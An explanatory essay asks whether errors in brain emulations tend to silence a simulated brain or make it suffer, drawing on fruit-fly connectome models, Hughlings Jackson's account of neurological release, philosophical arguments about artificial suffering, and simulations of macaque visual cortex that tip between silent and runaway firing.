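# Whether brain emulation errors tend toward silence or toward suffering

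## Emulation errors, and the difference between losing a function and releasing one

A brain emulation is a computer simulation that copies the internal mechanisms of a particular brain, including which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how each cell responds to its inputs. A close enough copy should do what the original does, for the same reasons. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and any first attempts will contain errors, because the instruments that map brains miss things and modellers have to fill the gaps with estimates. Some errors might switch functions off, leaving a copy that cannot see or remember, or that does nothing at all. Others might cause abnormal activity, which might amount to pain, fear or hallucination. If a running emulation could have experiences, it matters which outcome is likelier. Hardly anyone has written directly on this question, so most of the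 evidence has to come from related work on model neural networks, patients with brain damage, and the first simulations of insect brains.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes of behaviour, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. A fault in an emulation is a fault in a mechanism that corresponds to some part of a brain, so it is at least roughly comparable to an injury, which makes neurology relevant to emulation errors.

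### From brain tissue to running model

The work has four steps. The first is the scan. Researchers fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice under an electron microscope. The second is reconstructing the wiring. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people then check the tracing by hand. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Researchers usually measure the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes signals to another.

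The third step, giving each cell and synapse its properties, involves the most guessing, because electron microscopy shows shapes well but reveals little about chemistry. A connectome contains the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers take the missing values from recordings of living animals, where those exist, or from earlier publications, or they fit them to some known behaviour. In the last step, a computer runs the model by updating every cell's state in small time increments, ideally with a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

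For the cells themselves, most connectome-based models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a cell to a single voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down. When they stop, it drifts back to its resting value (the leak), and if it ever reaches a threshold the neuron fires a spike and resets. The cell's shape and internal chemistry drop out altogether. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the whole brain of a fruit fly this way, with two equations for every cell:

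dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the cell's recent input. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, rising if the upstream neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. The cell fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. The equations imply that about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting cell fire, and a single volley slightly smaller than that produces no spike.

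The cells in this model also don't fire spontaneously. When Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes per second, 455 of the 127,400 cells responded and the rest stayed silent. A real fly brain is never that quiet, and this difference affects what errors can do.

### What exists in late 2026

Work on the fruit fly is the furthest advanced. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other partners added the entire central nervous system of a male, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

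Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, mostly on living flies, and 91% were correct. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a simulated fly brain driving a virtual body. The virtual fly walks and grooms itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it cannot form a memory because nothing in the model changes with experience. In November, researchers presented a machine-learning model that connects the fly's wiring to 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). When the model was prompted to walk left or right, activity in the neurons that adjust gait resembled recordings from real flies.

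Within days of the male fly connectome's release, hobbyists had it "playing" video games, and at least one onlooker worried publicly that they were torturing a fly. Mineault checked the available code and found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. In some, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the gameplay.

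Work on mammals is far behind. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, out of some 70 million in the brain. A similar volume of human cortex holds about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully proofread 104. A group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, about as many as a human brain has, but it extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, and the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that a viable emulation would need a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No model had all of these. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error margin of 20 to 50 years. Schons expects early emulations to pool data from many individuals,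 which would introduce errors because a value measured in one brain may be wrong for another.

### Random, structured and systematic errors

Random errors are independent mistakes scattered over the emulation, and they arise mainly while software reconstructs the wiring. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the example of a fruit fly larva, where manual proofreading suggested that the reconstruction had missed synapses. The paper argues that such omissions may be rare for the volume of tissue and still add up, depending on where they fall and how robustly the network stores information. The resulting harm would be lost or distorted memory, similar to amnesia that erases a patient's past. Tracing software can also add wiring. Schons describes both split errors, which break one neuron into fragments, and merge errors,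 which fuse two neurons into one and give the emulation connections that the original brain never had.

A structured error is the loss or corruption of one identifiable part, such as a region, a pathway or a cell type. In the adult fly connectome that Shiu and colleagues used, for example, the taste neurons are less complete on the right side than on the left. This is probably because neurons at the periphery of the brain are hard to image and reconstruct, which would place the error in the first two steps. The team avoided the problem by stimulating only the left side in nearly all their simulations. Without that precaution, the model's sense of taste would presumably be weaker on the right, much like that of a patient with a damaged nerve.

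A systematic error applies one wrong rule or value everywhere, and it usually enters when modelers assign properties. Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength, the 0.275 millivolts above, which they chose so that a strong sugar signal would drive the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) at about 80% of its maximum. An error in that figure would affect some fifty million synapses. They also treated all glutamate as inhibitory, although this transmitter excites some fly neurons and inhibits others. About 24% of the neurons use it, and nobody can yet tell which effect it has at each connection across the brain. As a check, they reversed the rule.

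The reversal stopped bitter taste from inhibiting feeding in the model. In one set of tests, it also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 16%. A false positive was a case where the model's proboscis motor neuron fired but the living fly did not extend its proboscis. A single wrong setting had therefore both removed a function and added spurious activity, which counts against any theory that an error must do one or the other.

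Running the model adds further systematic errors. Linssen and Koene point to the length of the time step, which modellers often choose by rule of thumb, and to numerical precision, which is 64 bits per quantity by default but 8 or fewer in some models. Not every global mistake is serious, though. The image set used for the female fly connectome turned out to have left and right reversed, which misplaced every neuron but didn't change any of the connections.

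### Loss, release and irritation

Neurologists have long sorted the effects of brain damage by whether something has gone missing or something new has appeared. The British physician John Russell Reynolds made this distinction in 1861. According to Pearce's *Positive and negative cerebral symptoms*, Reynolds described negative symptoms, which included paralysis, coma and loss of sensation, as a negation of vital properties, and positive symptoms, which included jerking limbs, abnormal movements, hallucinations and paranoid delusions, as an excess of them. "Positive" means only that something has been added, and most of these positive symptoms are distressing. *Primary and Secondary Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia* also credits Reynolds with the point that a patient can show both kinds together.

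John Hughlings Jackson, a founder of clinical neurology, turned Reynolds's way of sorting symptoms into an explanation of them, a step Reynolds had not taken. Jackson set out this explanation most fully in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System*, which the British Medical Journal printed in 1884. He had taken from the philosopher Herbert Spencer the idea that evolution builds a nervous system by laying new layers over old ones.

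Jackson reasoned that the nervous system has three levels, and that each higher level represents the body's movements and sensations again in a more elaborate form and holds the lower ones in check. If a lesion destroys part of a higher level, the dead tissue does nothing, so the lesion itself can cause only a loss of function, which is the negative symptom. Anything new that the patient does or feels must come from surviving tissue at a lower level, which still works but is no longer restrained. Neurologists call this release. Jackson did not expect the released activity to replace the lost function, and according to *An introduction to the life and work of John Hughlings Jackson*, he held that it is less organised, less definite and more general than that function.

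Wiest (2012), in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, gives modern examples. A newborn's hand closes on whatever touches the palm, a reflex that helps young primates cling to their mothers. The reflex disappears as the frontal cortex matures and returns in some adults after frontal damage, so the circuit must have been there all along. In utilization behaviour, which usually follows frontal damage, patients feel compelled to pick up and use any object put in front of them, even when the examiner asks them to stop. Pathological laughter and crying come in fits that the patient cannot control, presumably from damage to pathways between the motor cortex and a brainstem centre for laughing and crying.

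Not everyone has accepted the hierarchy. Wiest, who favours Jackson's view, contrasts it with the theories of Donald Hebb and Karl Lashley, in which brain functions belong to networks spread across the cortex. If particular cells or regions provide the restraint, losing them in an emulation will release whatever they restrained. If the restraint is spread across the whole network, scattered missing synapses will weaken both it and the restrained circuit, and it is much less obvious that anything will be released.

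Jackson was writing about patients, so applying his account to emulations is an inference, but the fly model shows that the mechanism he described can operate in a simulated connectome. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna connects directly, through 78 synapses, to a cell that can trigger grooming, but barely activates it in the model or in living flies. Shiu and colleagues found three apparently inhibitory neurons between the two. When they silenced those three in the simulation, the touch neurons activated the grooming cell. Nobody had tried this in a living fly, but a reconstruction that missed the same three cells would have the same defect, and would groom in response to the wrong touch even though its remaining parts were intact.

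The same model fails to reproduce a case of release seen in real flies. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, although Phantom appears to be inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom probably inhibits a second inhibitory cell, which frees a third cell to drive the motor neuron. Activating Phantom has no effect in the simulation because the second cell was never firing. Release requires both active inhibition and enough excitatory drive to produce firing when that inhibition is removed. A model whose cells all start with no activity has little of either, so if it stayed quiet when damaged, that would be weak evidence about an emulation with realistic background activity.

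Besides release, positive symptoms can come from irritation, in which the abnormal tissue itself produces the activity. In a seizure, for example, neurons discharge excessively and recruit their neighbours. Jackson counted the convulsion as a positive phenomenon and paralysis as a negative one, as Hektoen International (2021) notes. A missing part of the brain can release other parts but cannot irritate them, while a part that is present with the wrong settings, such as synapses that are all too strong, could do either. Modellers can test whether simulated networks with such settings develop runaway activity.

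### Is it active, is it felt, is it bad?

An emulation error causes suffering only if it leaves organised activity, something feels that activity, and the feeling is unpleasant. If no organised activity remains, the result is silence. Many outcomes lie between the two, such as activity that nobody feels and experience that is odd but not bad.

One question is whether the error leaves organised activity. Silence means neural activity that is absent or too weak to support a function. A lack of outward behaviour doesn't establish silence, since an emulation whose motor output had failed might lie still while the rest of its neural activity continued. Spikes alone don't show that activity is organised, because a network can fire a great deal without doing anything that resembles perceiving or remembering. Evidence from simulations and patients is most useful for this part of the problem.

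Such activity may or may not be felt. In Shiu and colleagues' model, strong activation of the bitter-sensing neurons stops the response to sugar. This activity is organised and aversive, yet Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Linssen and Koene, discussing a complete and detailed human emulation, assume that the simulated brain would experience sensations. The two positions are compatible, and a damaged or half-finished human emulation would fall somewhere in the wide range between a fly model and a perfect copy.

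Outward signs are a poor guide to valence, the term philosophers and psychologists use for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Pathological crying looks like grief, but Wiest classes it as a disorder of emotional expression, a release of the mechanism that produces sobs, and the sobbing alone does not establish that the patient is sad. Sobbing from an emulation would be even harder to interpret, because its makers might have no reliable way to ask it how it felt.

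## Three answers: silence, suffering, or it depends on the error

The existing arguments about silence and suffering are partial, and most come from work on other questions, such as whether emulation is feasible or whether anyone should attempt it. Together, they can support three different answers. Most errors might silence an emulation, errors might often make it suffer, or the outcome might depend on the kind of error, in which case there is no general tendency.

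### Silence

The argument for silence is that suffering is something a brain does, like recognising faces, so damage can stop the brain from doing it.

1. Suffering is an organised function that needs many parts of a brain to work together.
2. An error large enough to upset that organisation will usually knock out at least one of the parts that suffering needs.
3. Brains absorb small errors, so a small error leaves an emulation feeling much as the original did.
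4. Few errors fall in between, where they would change what the emulation feels without stopping it from feeling.
5. Most errors therefore either make little difference or push the emulation towards silence.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) supports the first premise, although it argues for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. It lists four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. That self-model must include states with negative valence, roughly states the system wants to end. Finally, the system must be unable to experience those states as mere representations, a property Metzinger calls transparency. Someone in pain can doubt in the abstract that the pain is real, but it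 still feels real to them. Metzinger treats each condition as necessary for suffering but does not claim that the four together are sufficient.

A requirement with several parts is easy to break. If an error has an 80% chance of leaving each of the four conditions intact, and the chances are independent, all four stay intact only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each chance is 50%, all four stay intact about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the last three conditions all concern the same self-model and would tend to hold or fail together.

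Whether a part contributes to suffering may also depend on the parts around it. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, a LessWrong discussion of a draft paper by the researcher Anders Sandberg, one commenter argued that no computation is suffering in itself, because the same computation could serve a different function if the computations around it changed. If so, a pain circuit disconnected from the circuits it normally works with might keep firing without causing any pain. The circuit would still be active rather than silent, so the first two premises support an absence of suffering more than an absence of activity.

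The best available argument for the third premise comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who was defending the feasibility of emulation. His Overcoming Bias post *Signal Mappers Decouple* answers the writer Timothy Lee, who had compared emulating a brain to forecasting the weather. Lee pointed out that engineers can emulate one computer on another because a human designer specified which details matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers have to guess what to leave out, and Lee expected their small inaccuracies to compound.

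Hanson answers that evolution took the place of a designer. A signal processor is a system whose function is to maintain some intended relation between inputs and outputs. An ear is one, and Hanson thinks a brain is too. Any such system has far more physical properties than signals, and it could not maintain the intended relation if those other properties kept affecting the signals. A working signal processor must therefore keep the two largely separate, which Hanson calls decoupling. The weather has no such function and no such separation. To emulate a brain, modellers need only identify the signals and copy, accurately enough, how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. As evidence, Hanson cites 200,000 people with artificial ears, which work without a detailed simulation of the biological ear. People also keep functioning after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses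 of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters.

In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee objected that Hanson had changed the claim from copying a brain without understanding it to working out which of its signals matter. Lee added that detailed knowledge of small parts doesn't always make the whole predictable, and gave protein folding as an example. Hanson replied that proteins, like the weather, don't process signals, and that good models of each cell type would be enough.

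Other critics rejected Hanson's premise that minds are signal processors. A response on Econlib (2012) dismisses the "standard theories" he cites for it as "eccentric tautologies". If the description is true of minds by definition, it can't be used to work out how much error a mind will tolerate. A critic on Overcoming Bias argued that cognition, unlike sensation, doesn't seem built to keep a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, because its function is to find whatever output suits the environment. If so, the success of artificial ears is poor evidence about planning or emotion.

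Even if Hanson is right about all of this, decoupling supports only part of the silence argument. It suggests that modellers can leave out physical details that carry no signals. But missed synapses and transmitters with the wrong sign are errors in the signals themselves, and there is no general reason to expect a brain to be unaffected by those. The drug example does involve signals, but Hanson was arguing that emulations could replace human workers, so the test was whether people could still do most jobs. Many people work while anxious or in pain, so passing that test doesn't rule out suffering.

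An emulation that absorbs an error also keeps whatever capacity for suffering it had. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) describes pain and suffering computationally, as part of how a system regulates its behaviour, and expresses doubt that anything could do the same job without suffering. On that view, an emulation that works well enough to look after itself would also be able to suffer from ordinary causes, even if its errors caused no suffering.

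The weakest premise is that few errors fall in between. Neither Metzinger's conditions nor Hanson's decoupling gives any reason to think this middle range is narrow, and neurologists see patients every day whose brains no longer work normally but who can still suffer. A defender of silence could reply that these patients are unrepresentative, because a stroke damages one area and leaves the rest of the brain working, whereas an early emulation might have errors in every region at once and never work well enough to suffer.

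That reply has some force, but it concerns an emulation's final state, and an emulation might suffer before reaching it. Metzinger proposes that the smallest unit of suffering is a single moment of experience in which a negative state forms part of the self. A run that collapsed into silence after a minute could contain many such moments, and its makers could restart it as often as they liked.

### Suffering

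The opposite argument begins with what an emulation is a copy of.

1. An emulation copies a brain that can suffer, so it contains circuits for pain and fear unless an error removes them.
2. In patients, brain damage often releases the circuits that survive it, and many of the resulting symptoms are distressing.
3. Early emulations will have defects that nobody designed and that nobody may notice.
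4. A mind can suffer without being capable or accurate.
5. Errors in early emulations will therefore often cause suffering, and it may go on for a long time.

A bolder version adds that distress is the state into which a failing brain falls by default, but the argument can do without this.

Metzinger has defended the third and fourth premises since *Being No One*, his 2003 book about consciousness and the self. In a warning quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asks readers to imagine scientists applying for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits so they can study how the infants develop. An ethics committee would presumably refuse. Yet he argues that the first machines to meet the minimum requirements for consciousness could be like those infants, with all kinds of deficits in how they function and represent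 the world. They would experience those deficits and have no political representatives.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger argues that a self-model doesn't have to be accurate to cause suffering. He says even a robot without control of its attention, abstract reasoning or any social understanding could meet all four conditions, so losing its higher abilities would not by itself protect an emulation. He also describes suffering as a state in which a system cannot escape an internal representation of its own continuing loss of control and coherence. An emulation full of errors might really be losing both, and if its self-model represented that loss, it could suffer from the errors themselves, although Metzinger does not apply the idea to emulations.

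*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the case for such a ban is unsound as it stands because of a category error. One disputed question is whether conscious artefacts would cause human-like suffering on a global scale. The claim that the suffering would be human-like is easier to defend for emulations than for other machines, because an emulation copies a human brain.

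Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and philosopher then at Oxford, has written more directly about emulations. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) considers what that duty might involve. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg reasons that if ethics forbids ending the life of a human patient, it also forbids switching off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could accumulate large numbers of emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg also said that an emulation might have an existence not worth experiencing or be unable to express its wishes.

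All this supports the premise that early emulations will be defective. It is weaker support for the conclusion that they will suffer, since brain damage can cause amnesia or coma as easily as pain.

Sandberg's best-known recommendation is to give emulations the benefit of the doubt, by assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* reports that, for animals, this means treating the emulation like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Such evidence might be internal activity quite unlike the real animal's, or perhaps something resembling a seizure, though Sandberg finds that case more worrying. On the blog aleph.se, Sandberg adds that modellers have practical reasons to assume their simulations feel nothing, because the assumption saves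 work and avoids conflict. These are good reasons for caution, and for measures such as virtual painkillers, but they don't make suffering any more probable, and someone who expected silence could follow the same rule.

Part of the third premise is that nobody may notice the defects. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports this worry from several philosophers, including Metzinger. They fear that researchers might accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale, through engineering errors or because they cannot tell when a system has become conscious and what its consciousness is like. The same ignorance would then prevent researchers from stopping it. Chomanski considers this a serious moral problem but assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers have found ways to limit suffering, and focuses instead on the power that creators would hold over their emulations. The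 paper therefore does not estimate how often an engineering error would cause suffering.

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley (2022) think emulation might make suffering easier to notice. They doubt that anyone can identify suffering from a machine's behaviour or circuitry, so they propose building only advanced systems that a series of small replacements could connect to a normally functioning human. In one thought experiment, engineers replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job, while the person looks at a red apple. If the all-chip brain had very different experiences, then somewhere in the series there would be two neighbouring versions that differed in no more than a tenth of their parts but had noticeably different experiences. If an engineer switched back and forth between them, the apple would look red, then green, but the person would notice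 nothing because the brain would work in the same way throughout.

Saad and Bradley find that implausible in a rational person. They conclude that the final version, if conscious, has experiences similar to the original's. Researchers could then watch it for the functional signs of suffering known from humans and keep it out of those states.

The argument works only if every replacement preserves the way the brain functions. An emulation with serious errors doesn't meet that condition, so the argument gives no reason to believe that the emulation's experiences resemble a healthy person's. Saad and Bradley consider extending the test to people with impairments, provided that others can find out what those people experience. This might cover an emulation whose faults happened to match a known injury. Most faulty emulations would probably not match any person, and their makers would have much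 less evidence about what the emulations experience.

The suffering argument is weakest where it moves from patients to emulations. Most patients still have intact, active circuits that damage elsewhere can release. An early emulation might have too little activity for that, as the fly model did when activating Phantom had no effect. Metzinger also moves quickly from having a deficit to experiencing one. An emulation that had lost its memory for faces, along with whatever would have registered the loss, might not feel that anything was missing.

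A defender could answer that researchers will keep correcting a model that is too quiet to show release, and that a late version with realistic background activity and a few remaining faults will be much more like a patient. On this view, the danger is greatest shortly before the project succeeds. Researchers could also produce many of these nearly correct versions. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical issues.

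### It depends on the error

Someone could accept most of the evidence on both sides and still deny that errors have any overall direction.

1. Losing cells that excite others tends to remove activity, losing cells that inhibit others tends to release it, and one wrong value applied everywhere can do either.
2. Only some circuits affect valence, so the same amount of damage can matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another.
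3. Each method of scanning and modelling produces its own mixture of errors, and the mixture will change as the methods improve.
4. There is therefore no general tendency for emulation errors to cause silence or suffering.

Nobody appears to have defended the third answer, that the outcome depends on the error, as a thesis about emulations, but several people hold parts of it. Linssen and Koene, writing about missed synapses, and Jackson, writing about lesions, both say the outcome depends on what is lost. Reversing the glutamate rule in the fly model had effects in both directions.

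Saad and Bradley give two examples that concern valence. In pain asymbolia, people feel the sensory side of pain but don't find it unpleasant. A fault that reproduced this condition in an emulation would remove suffering and leave much else working. Saad and Bradley also warn that leaving out a global workspace, which makes information available across the whole brain, could increase the risk of suffering. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on such a workspace, so an engineer might omit it as a precaution. The omission might make consciousness less likely but increase the chance of frustrated goals by more, raising the overall risk.

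An error's severity matters as well as its type. Metzinger holds that the unexpected disintegration of a self-model typically signals danger to the whole organism, and that the accompanying loss of predictability is a mark of suffering. But he also holds that a system with no coherent self-model cannot suffer. These claims suggest that the same error could cause suffering as it grew, then end that suffering once it left no coherent self-model.

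Each premise of this third argument is hard to dispute, but even if an error's effect depends on its type, the effects may not balance out. Whether a fall breaks a bone depends on the height, the landing and the person's age, but most falls break nothing. If nearly all the errors in real emulations were missed synapses, and missed synapses mostly weakened activity, then emulation errors would tend towards silence, whatever rarer errors could do.

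The best reply is that falls happen in a fairly stable world, while emulation errors depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A tendency found in one laboratory's emulations might vanish when the laboratory bought a better microscope or changed its rule for setting synaptic strengths. An emulation would also contain many errors, which might interact. Missing synapses could quiet a circuit that a wrong setting had made too active, or remove the inhibition that was keeping the wrong setting harmless. Someone who gives this reply concedes that a particular project could have a tendency, which its researchers could try to measure, but maintains that nobody can work out the direction from the mere fact that an emulation contains errors.

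### The factual disagreements

People who agreed on every value judgement could still choose different answers, because they could disagree about the following questions of fact.

- How many errors are too large for an emulation to absorb and too small to stop it from feeling anything?
- Does suffering need most of a brain to work together, or could a small part produce it after the rest had failed?
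- Would a faulty emulation have enough background activity for released circuits to become active?
- Does a system suffer while its self-model is falling apart, and if so, for how long?
- Do failing brains drift towards distress, or towards no emotional state in particular?
- Would the errors in real emulations be mostly missing connections, lost parts or wrong settings?
- When several kinds of error occur together, do their effects add up, cancel out or produce something that none of them would cause alone?

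## Whether simulated brains with wrong settings fall quiet or become overactive

Several of these factual questions depend on how active a faulty emulation would be. Existing simulations offer some evidence, because a model built from the best available measurements rarely behaves like a brain when first run. Modellers then adjust the settings and mostly publish the adjusted version. The early runs are a better guide to what errors do, since their settings are wrong in ways nobody chose. A few groups have described their early runs in detail.

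### A visual cortex with two nearly silent layers

*Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015), from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, gives the fullest account. It describes a model of the 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex involved in vision. The model represents each area with a patch of one square millimetre. Nearly every patch has four layers of cells, numbered 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 from the surface down, and each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory population. In total, the model has 4.13 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 24 billion synapses.

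The model's wiring combines many tracing studies rather than copying one monkey's brain. In these studies, researchers inject a marker into one area and look for labelled cells elsewhere. Where measurements were missing, the team relied on statistical regularities. For example, connections between areas thin out exponentially with distance, so the team used distance to estimate the unmeasured ones. The proportions of excitatory and inhibitory cells came from cats. Random spike trains replaced the input that these areas would normally get from the rest of the brain.

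When the team ran this model, layers 2/3 and 4 fired at realistic rates, but in most areas the excitatory cells of layers 5 and 6 barely fired, though both groups are active in living animals. *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) gives average rates of 0.09 spikes a second for the layer 5 cells and 0.00002 for the layer 6 cells, or about one spike every 14 hours in layer 6.

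Giving those cells a few per cent more input, the obvious remedy, sent the model into a state where almost every population fired far too fast. Schuecker and colleagues treat anything above 30 spikes per second as unrealistic. In this state, many neurons fired at regular intervals and close to their maximum rate of 500 spikes per second. That maximum is set by the refractory period, the 2 milliseconds after each spike when a cell cannot fire again.

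The group also worked out a mathematical theory of the model, which puts the tipping point even closer to the original settings. Starting from an inactive network, the theory predicts the low state if the drive to layer 5 is 1.007662217 times its original value, and the high state if it is 1.007662218 times. (Layer 6 gets a somewhat larger increase in both cases.) Two layers were nearly silent with the original drive, and these small increases were enough to make most of the visual cortex fire uncontrollably.

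### Why one network can have two stable states

Schuecker and colleagues explain the jump with a much smaller network, a single population of identical excitatory neurons. Each neuron has K connections from its own population and K from outside, all of strength J. The population fires at a rate ν, and the outside sources fire at a rate ν_ext, the external drive. Together they push each neuron's voltage towards an average level μ above rest:

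μ = τ_m K J (ν + ν_ext)

Here τ_m is the membrane time constant (T in the fly model's equations), which is 10 milliseconds. The firing threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. A function Φ gives the rate at which a neuron fires when it receives this input. The population's own firing is part of that input, so its rate can hold steady only where the output matches the rate that went in:

Φ(ν, ν_ext) = ν

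Each solution is called a fixed point. To find the solutions, the group follows the equation

dν/ds = Φ(ν, ν_ext) − ν

in which s is a computational device and does not represent real time. If neurons receiving a rate ν respond with a higher one, the rate climbs, and if they respond with a lower one, it falls. A fixed point is stable when the rate returns to it after a small disturbance. Such a state is an attractor, a state of activity that a network settles into from many starting points.

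The full version of Φ includes random fluctuations in the input and needs a computer. Without them, it reduces to a formula that anyone can check by hand:

Φ = 1 / (τ_r + τ_m ln(μ / (μ − 15 mV))) if μ is above 15 mV, and 0 otherwise

where τ_r is the refractory period. Suppose K is 90 and J is 0.1 millivolts, figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Then μ in millivolts is 0.09 × (ν + ν_ext).

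An external drive of 160 spikes per second brings μ to 14.4 millivolts on its own, just short of the threshold, so a silent population stays silent. If something briefly makes the population fire at 5 spikes per second, μ rises to 14.85, which is still too low, and the activity dies out. If it fires at 20 spikes per second, μ reaches 16.2 and the neurons respond at about 36 spikes per second. That raises μ again, and the rate climbs until it settles at 64. Above that rate, the neurons fire less than they receive. At 80 spikes per second, for example, they respond with only 72.

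The same calculation for three levels of drive gives these fixed points, in spikes per second:

| External drive | Stable low rate | Tipping point | Stable high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 17 | 51 |
| 160 | 0 | 7 | 64 |
| 170 | none | none | 74 |

Raising the outside input from 150 to 160 leaves the population silent but reduces the disturbance needed to switch it to the high state from 17 spikes per second to 7. At 170, the outside input alone exceeds the threshold, so the silent state no longer exists.

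Schuecker and colleagues use the same three drives but include the random fluctuations, so the numbers differ and neurons in the low state fire slowly instead of not at all. The sequence is similar. At low drive only the low state exists, at a drive of 160 two states are stable, and at higher drive the low state stops being stable.

The second state exists because the neurons excite one another. Once their firing passes the tipping point, it supplies enough input to keep itself going. The state also depends on the shape of Φ, which rises steeply just above the threshold and then flattens, so the response can match the incoming rate at more than one point.

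Inhibition can prevent this. In a standard network where inhibition balances excitation, extra firing triggers enough inhibition to cancel it, and only one fixed point remains. But if two such networks excite each other strongly enough, the second stable state returns. The macaque model is vulnerable to this because all the connections between its areas are excitatory.

### A correction smaller than the measurement error

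To repair the model, the group located its tipping points and calculated which connections controlled them. The first correction weakened the excitatory loop between two areas at the front of the brain, 46 and FEF, and changed the number of connections that populations receive by an average of only 2.3%. Three further corrections mostly weakened connections from layer 5. Together, the four corrections changed the number of connections by an average of 11.3%.

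After that, the group could raise the drive to layer 5 by 12.5%, and to layer 6 by more, without making the model overactive. They could also reduce the strength of inhibitory synapses from 16 to 11 times that of excitatory ones. Layer 5's excitatory cells now fired at 3 spikes per second and layer 6's at 0.4, and every population's rate was between 0.05 and 30 spikes per second.

These corrections were well within the uncertainty of the data. Experiments on the same local connections differ by about 30% (one standard deviation), while the group changed the local connection probabilities by 9% on average. They removed 35 of the 603 connections between areas, and most of those were based on a single tracer injection. The local wiring of layer 5, which strongly influenced the whole model, came from a set of reconstructed cells that included only two excitatory neurons from that layer.

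A full connectome of one brain would remove much of this uncertainty about the number of connections, so the macaque model may exaggerate how badly an emulation would start out. But a connectome does not contain the exact strength of each synapse. The equation for μ multiplies the number of connections K by their strength J, so making every synapse 11% too strong changes the average input as much as adding 11% more synapses. A team with a perfect wiring diagram could still end up on either side of a tipping point by choosing the wrong strengths.

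When synapses between areas were as strong as those within them, Schmidt and colleagues' model had realistic firing rates, but the areas hardly influenced one another, a flaw that checking only the firing rates would have missed. To fix it, they had to make the long-range synapses onto excitatory cells 1.9 times as strong and those onto inhibitory cells 3.8 times as strong. Bursts of activity then spread across the model, and the areas became active together in patterns like those in brain scans taken at rest.

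In the final version, activity tended to travel from higher visual areas down to lower ones, as it does in people who imagine a scene. A simulated cortex with no visual input can therefore produce organised activity of a kind that accompanies an experience in a person. The resemblance is only in the direction of travel, though, and is no reason to think that the model pictured anything.

The model also lacks several mechanisms that stabilize activity in a living cortex. Real synapses weaken temporarily with heavy use, neurons fire less readily after sustained activity, and over longer periods cells rescale their synapses to keep their firing within limits. Schuecker and colleagues expect these mechanisms to keep biological networks further from instability than their model was. An emulation that omitted them would probably be easier to destabilize than the brain it copied, even if all its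 other settings were right.
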